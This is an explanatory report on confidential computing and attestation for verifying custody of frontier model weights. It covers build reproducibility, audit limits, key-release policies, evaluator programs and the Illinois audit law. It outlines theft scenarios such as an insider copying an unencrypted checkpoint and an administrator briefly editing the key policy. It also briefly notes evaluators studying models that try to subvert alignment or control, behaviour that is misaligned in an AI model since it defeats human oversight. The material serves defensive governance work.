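A channel that sends conversations to human reviewers is riskier, since it releases whole conversations by design, and a compromised program could hide weights in them. A strict daily quota would limit this leak. At 100 conversations a day of 4 kilobytes each, sending out a terabyte of weights would take more than 6,800 years. The quota would also stop reviewers from reading conversations in bulk, but it wouldn't stop them from reading those of one chosen person.

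## What an outsider can verify

An iPhone checks the server's attestation itself when it sends a prompt to Private Cloud Compute. For model weights, the developer's key-release service checks the attestation of any machine requesting the key that decrypts them, and the developer doesn't have to show the result to anyone else.

### Who receives the proof

Tinfoil (2025) describes a check in which its client software refuses to connect to a server whose measurement doesn't match a public log. Every user's device runs this check, and a researcher who distrusts the company can run it too.

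When confidential computing protects model weights, the attestation evidence stays among the parties to the deployment. In NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, it goes to a key-management system that applies the developer's policy. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* includes an audit record of attestations and key releases that leaves out prompts, weights and keys. Whoever keeps that record could show it to an outsider without revealing the model, but the key exchange works without this disclosure.

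| | Private prompts | Protected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | The developer's key-release service |
| When | Before the user sends a prompt | Usually when a machine starts |
| Where the expected measurement is | Ideally in a public log | In the developer's policy |
| Who learns that a check failed | The user | The developer |

A user can insist on proof by withholding prompts until the server provides it. A regulator who worries that criminals might steal a dangerous model has no secret that the server needs, and neither do the people the model might harm, so they can only ask the developer for evidence or get a law that requires it.

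The evidence would be easy to share. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that an auditor could request attestations the same way a user's software does, without seeing anyone's data. A company could give an auditor the right to request attestations from all of its deployments. Gloria Z wrote the post during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are the author's own.

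### From source code to a running machine

An attestation contains a hash, which means little until someone connects it to code that a person can read. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the program serving a model could copy the weights out. The outsider has to:

1. read the source code and look for any way that the weights or their key could leave the TEE;
2. build the program from that source and confirm that the result matches the binary the developer uses;
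3. compare the binary's hash with the measurement that the developer has published;
4. send a fresh nonce to the machine and check that its attestation contains that measurement.

Unless the outsider also checks that the binary was built from the source code, the source may be harmless while the machine runs a program that somebody altered during the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer three ways to link a binary to its source.

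The strongest check an outsider can make is a fully reproducible build. One party builds the program and publishes the binary, and others rebuild it and compare the results, so it doesn't matter who builds the published version. But the build usually has three stages (compiling the program, assembling a container image and packaging that image for the TEE), and all three must give identical results. One different timestamp is enough to change the hash. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet normal practice, and that inference software may be especially hard to reproduce because it is complex and often closed.

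If the build isn't reproducible, an expert can compare the binary with the source using analysis tools such as BinDiff. This relies more on the expert's judgment, since a compiler can translate the same source in many ways and a small malicious change may look like a difference introduced by the compiler.

The remaining option is to use a binary from a third party or an open-source project, which vouches for it by one of the other two methods. Gloria Z describes a common variation in which a build service, such as GitHub Actions, compiles the code and signs a statement about what it built. Everyone then has to trust the build service. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which also hosts Claude, so a developer worried about its hosts might hesitate to use GitHub Actions.

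Without one of these checks, whoever controls the build could hide a function in the program that leaks data, even if no attacker has touched the build machine. If the developer builds the program, the host and the users can't rule out a function that reveals prompts. WhatsApp's users are in roughly this position, because Meta builds the virtual machines itself. If the host builds the program, the developer can't rule out a function that reveals the weights.

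An independent rebuild helps protect a developer's weights even though the developer has no reason to steal them, because it would expose an employee who had secretly added code that copies them to the build after the reviewers finished.

#### Public code, secret weights

Publishing the program doesn't reveal the model, because the weights and architecture description reach the loader later as encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either sharing the program's source code between the developer and the host or making it public, which would let users audit it too.

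Leading developers may still resist outside verification because code tuned to run one model quickly can reveal how that model is built. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) says that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. Gloria Z leaves open whether a company can keep such details private without making the system too hard to audit.

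As a compromise, a developer can publish only the program's measurement and show the source code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The public would depend on the auditor's judgment, but the developer couldn't quietly swap in a different program, because its measurement wouldn't match the published one.

### What one attestation proves

Suppose an auditor sends a random nonce to a machine that serves a model and receives a valid attestation. At best, the auditor learns that specific code was loaded on a specific chip, that the chip signed the attestation after the auditor chose the nonce, and that the model's weights have a particular hash. Each of these conclusions holds only under certain conditions.

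An outsider can be sure of the code only if the measurement covers everything that affects the program's behavior. Gloria Z considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely failure, because a setting or start-up option outside the measurement can change what an approved program does. A measurement taken at launch also doesn't rule out an attacker taking control of the operating system later.

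The chip's identity depends on the manufacturer's keys, so the manufacturer, or a thief who has extracted a key, could forge the chip's signed report. The evidence also varies with the hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, reports that a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip itself. The post also found no public sign of it on Amazon's Trainium. If a model runs on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, as Claude does, an auditor could get a chip's own signed report from only some of the machines.

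The launch measurement covers the software but not the weights, which arrive afterwards, so the program has to hash the weights as they load and add the result to the signed report. The hash doesn't reveal the weights. The procedure for computing it must be specified precisely and cover every number in a fixed order. Gloria Z warns that with a careless procedure, two quite different models could have the same hash. The program might also compute the hash before it converts the weights to a less precise format, in which case the auditor would have checked a different version from the one that runs.

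Even with every condition met, the auditor has learned about one machine.

| Auditor's question | Does a valid attestation answer it? | What else the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did this machine start the program I reviewed? | Yes | Nothing, if the measurement is complete |
| Is this the model that the developer named? | Yes, if the program hashes the weights correctly | The published hash |
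| Is there a plaintext copy somewhere else? | No | Storage inventories, backup records and access logs |
| Did anyone change the key-release policy yesterday? | No | A history of the policy that its editors cannot rewrite |
| Have I seen every machine? | No | Purchase records, inspections, and power and network data |

Server attestation doesn't show an outsider whether someone temporarily changed the policy that controls the master key. Suppose an administrator adds a rule letting their own account use the key, decrypts the weights, and deletes the rule an hour later. The next morning, every server gives the same attestation as before, because the theft never involved a server.

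Completeness is harder still. Gloria Z explains that a host can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the one an auditor has checked, and neither can see what the other is doing. The post is mainly about international agreements to limit the training of powerful models. It considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of that capacity. The hidden 100 GPUs could reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in less than four months:

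100 × 10^15 operations per second × 10^7 seconds = 10^24 operations

An inspector looking for secret training has months to notice a fairly small discrepancy. Verifying custody of the weights leaves much less margin for error, because one unlisted machine or disk with a plaintext copy is enough to break custody.

### An audit that passes

Suppose a developer serves one model on 2,000 machines. An auditor sends a different nonce to each machine and receives 2,000 valid attestations. They all contain the same model hash and the measurement of a program that the auditor has read and rebuilt. The developer's records show exactly 2,000 key releases. Suppose also that the list of machines is complete, so this is the best result the auditor could get.

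During training, the developer saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few hours so that engineers could resume after a crash. One checkpoint from the last day of the final training stage is still in the research team's storage, unencrypted, because someone wanted to compare it with the finished model. Sixty people can read it, and one of them copies it and takes it home.

All 2,000 attestations are still true, and the key-release records are accurate because the thief never asked for a key. The stolen model is probably almost as capable as the finished one, since the last day of training is unlikely to have changed it much.

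The published hash won't help the auditor find the checkpoint, because the last day of training changed the weights slightly, and changing even one weight produces an entirely different hash. Compressing the finished model or saving it in another format also changes the hash. The auditor would do better to search by size, asking for a list of every storage location that holds enough data to be a copy of the model, who can read it, and what data has left it. But that list comes from the developer's own systems and staff, without a chip's signature to verify it.

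A developer can promise to destroy leftover copies of the weights, but no attestation can prove that nobody kept one. Confidential training would help more, because an attestation could then show that the training program writes only encrypted checkpoints. The auditor would still need to know that no other program had handled the weights.

### Proposals for giving outsiders evidence

Several proposals would let outsiders confirm which model they are dealing with. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a "verifiable clean room", in which an auditor's tests are run on a developer's weights inside a TEE. The auditor receives only the agreed results and proof of which weights and code produced them. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The think tank used a tool that reads the model's internal values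 as it runs.

Confidential mode made this work take about a third longer, compared with about 7% longer for ordinary use of the same model. Most of the extra delay arose because the tool can't read those values while the GPU replays a recorded series of commands. The delay is tolerable for an audit, and McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, say engineers could reduce it by recording the commands for the layers that the auditor isn't examining. The trial used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it isn't yet evidence that a developer would put its most valuable weights into such a room.

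*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes giving users evidence as well. The result of a safety test and its attestation would go into a transparency log, and a user would later receive proof that a reply came from the model that passed the test. If the reply is harmful, the user could take it to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something. An individual internet draft by Sharif covers digital signatures for weights and for the particular machines that run them.

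These schemes connect a model to its test results. They don't show who else has a copy, because a stolen copy has the same hash and valid signature as the original.

A LessWrong post, *safety cases we can check together 2*, proposes that developers publish a hash of each model version they deploy, record its safety tests inside a TEE, and place an identical copy in escrow. The escrowed copy would let a later investigator examine the exact model that people had used. It would also be another copy that could be stolen, so the organization holding it would need security as good as the developer's.

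Gloria Z lists ways to look for undeclared activity. An inspector can meter a building's electricity and network traffic, since training and inference leave different patterns, or rerun randomly chosen declared jobs. The inspector can also require a GPU to do a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if a particular set of weights is already in its memory. These checks were designed to account for computing power, so they would miss an unencrypted checkpoint stored on a disk, which uses almost none.

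Gloria Z is hopeful that commercial demand for private AI will pay for much of the necessary engineering, but names two problems without a settled solution: proving that the declared machines are the only ones, and relying on a few manufacturers to create or certify the chips' keys. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let outsiders inspect more of the hardware, although they would still have to trust whoever fabricates it.

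#### Sharing control of the key

Some of the missing evidence concerns the key-release policy, and an organizational change could remedy this. The Intel verification service that Lugani and Narjala announced separates the verifier from the host, but the developer still decides what the policy allows.

Polygon, a blockchain company, describes a stronger arrangement for digital wallets, in which independent organizations operate the key policies, the measurement of the protected program is public, and every response comes with an attestation. Polygon says neither it nor its administrators can use a customer's key on their own.

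A developer could do the same by requiring both its own signature and an outside organization's for any change to the policy. In the earlier example of a stolen administrator account, the thief's edit would then fail without the second signature. The outside organization would need staff on call and would become a target itself, and a dispute could lock the developer out of its own model. Wallets are also an easier case because their keys are created inside the TEE, so there are no earlier copies. With weights, shared control would protect the encrypted file but not the checkpoint it was made from.

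A public log of policy changes would be less intrusive. Each new version would get a dated entry listing the measurements of the software that may receive the key, much as Apple's log lists the software that may receive prompts. The key-release service would run in a TEE and release the key only under policies already in the log, and outsiders could confirm this by checking its attestation.

An administrator who changed the rule at two o'clock and undid the change at three would leave two permanent entries in the log. The service could also wait 48 hours before accepting a new measurement, to give people time to object. Removing a measurement should take effect at once, because a delay would give thieves two more days to exploit a flawed program. The log would reveal how often the developer updates its software, which seems a minor drawback. The log would be useless if a copy of the master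 key existed outside the service.

### What developers publish now

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to publish attestations that show how it controls access to its weights. The closest thing is the model hash in Meta's log for WhatsApp, but the hash doesn't show who else can read the file.

In August 2026, the technology company noze concluded in *Cryptographic proofs over inference* that the evidence a business can show an auditor today is a log. On Amazon Bedrock, the log of requests is off by default. It records what customers did with a model, so it is of little use for establishing who could have copied the weights. noze adds that Anthropic called its own published scheme for releasing keys "just a sketch".

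Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the security of model weights, in an appendix about how the company monitors its own use of AI. A report like this gives outsiders the developer's account of its controls. They can question that account but can't check it the way a phone checks a server.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could in principle look for stray checkpoints, but their announced tasks are mostly about how the models behave.

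| Evaluator | Company | Announced work | Names custody of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | No |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models, their alignment and their safeguards | No |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control | No |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No |

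METR has the broadest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, so a future review could cover the section on weights. But METR's first assessment under the new access was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. An audit of weight security would probably face at least as many redactions, since a detailed account of the controls would also help a thief.

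OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will work on four topics, all about models that undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised.

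Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what access embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

#### Audits under Illinois law

State law comes closer to covering custody. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. The audits begin in 2028.

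The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties", which covers both employees and hosts. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied.

The act doesn't define "unreleased". It could mean any weights that the developer hasn't given to the public, which would include those of Claude or ChatGPT. But the act also requires developers to state each model's "release date", which seems to mean the day the model becomes available for use. On that reading, this requirement would stop covering a model's weights on the day customers could first use the model. The broader reading makes more sense, since the weights are still worth stealing after the launch.

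The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. With this access, the auditor can ask for the storage inventory that the attestations in the example couldn't supply. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the findings.

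The act sets no minimum level of security and doesn't mention attestation, so the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework requires every checkpoint to be encrypted, the forgotten file is a violation, but if it only limits access to authorized staff, sixty authorized readers may be compliant. There is also little outside guidance. elsiejang1 found that the US standards agency NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, before the first GPUs with the feature shipped.

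The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer that discovered a theft before it led to any injury would not have to report it under that rule.
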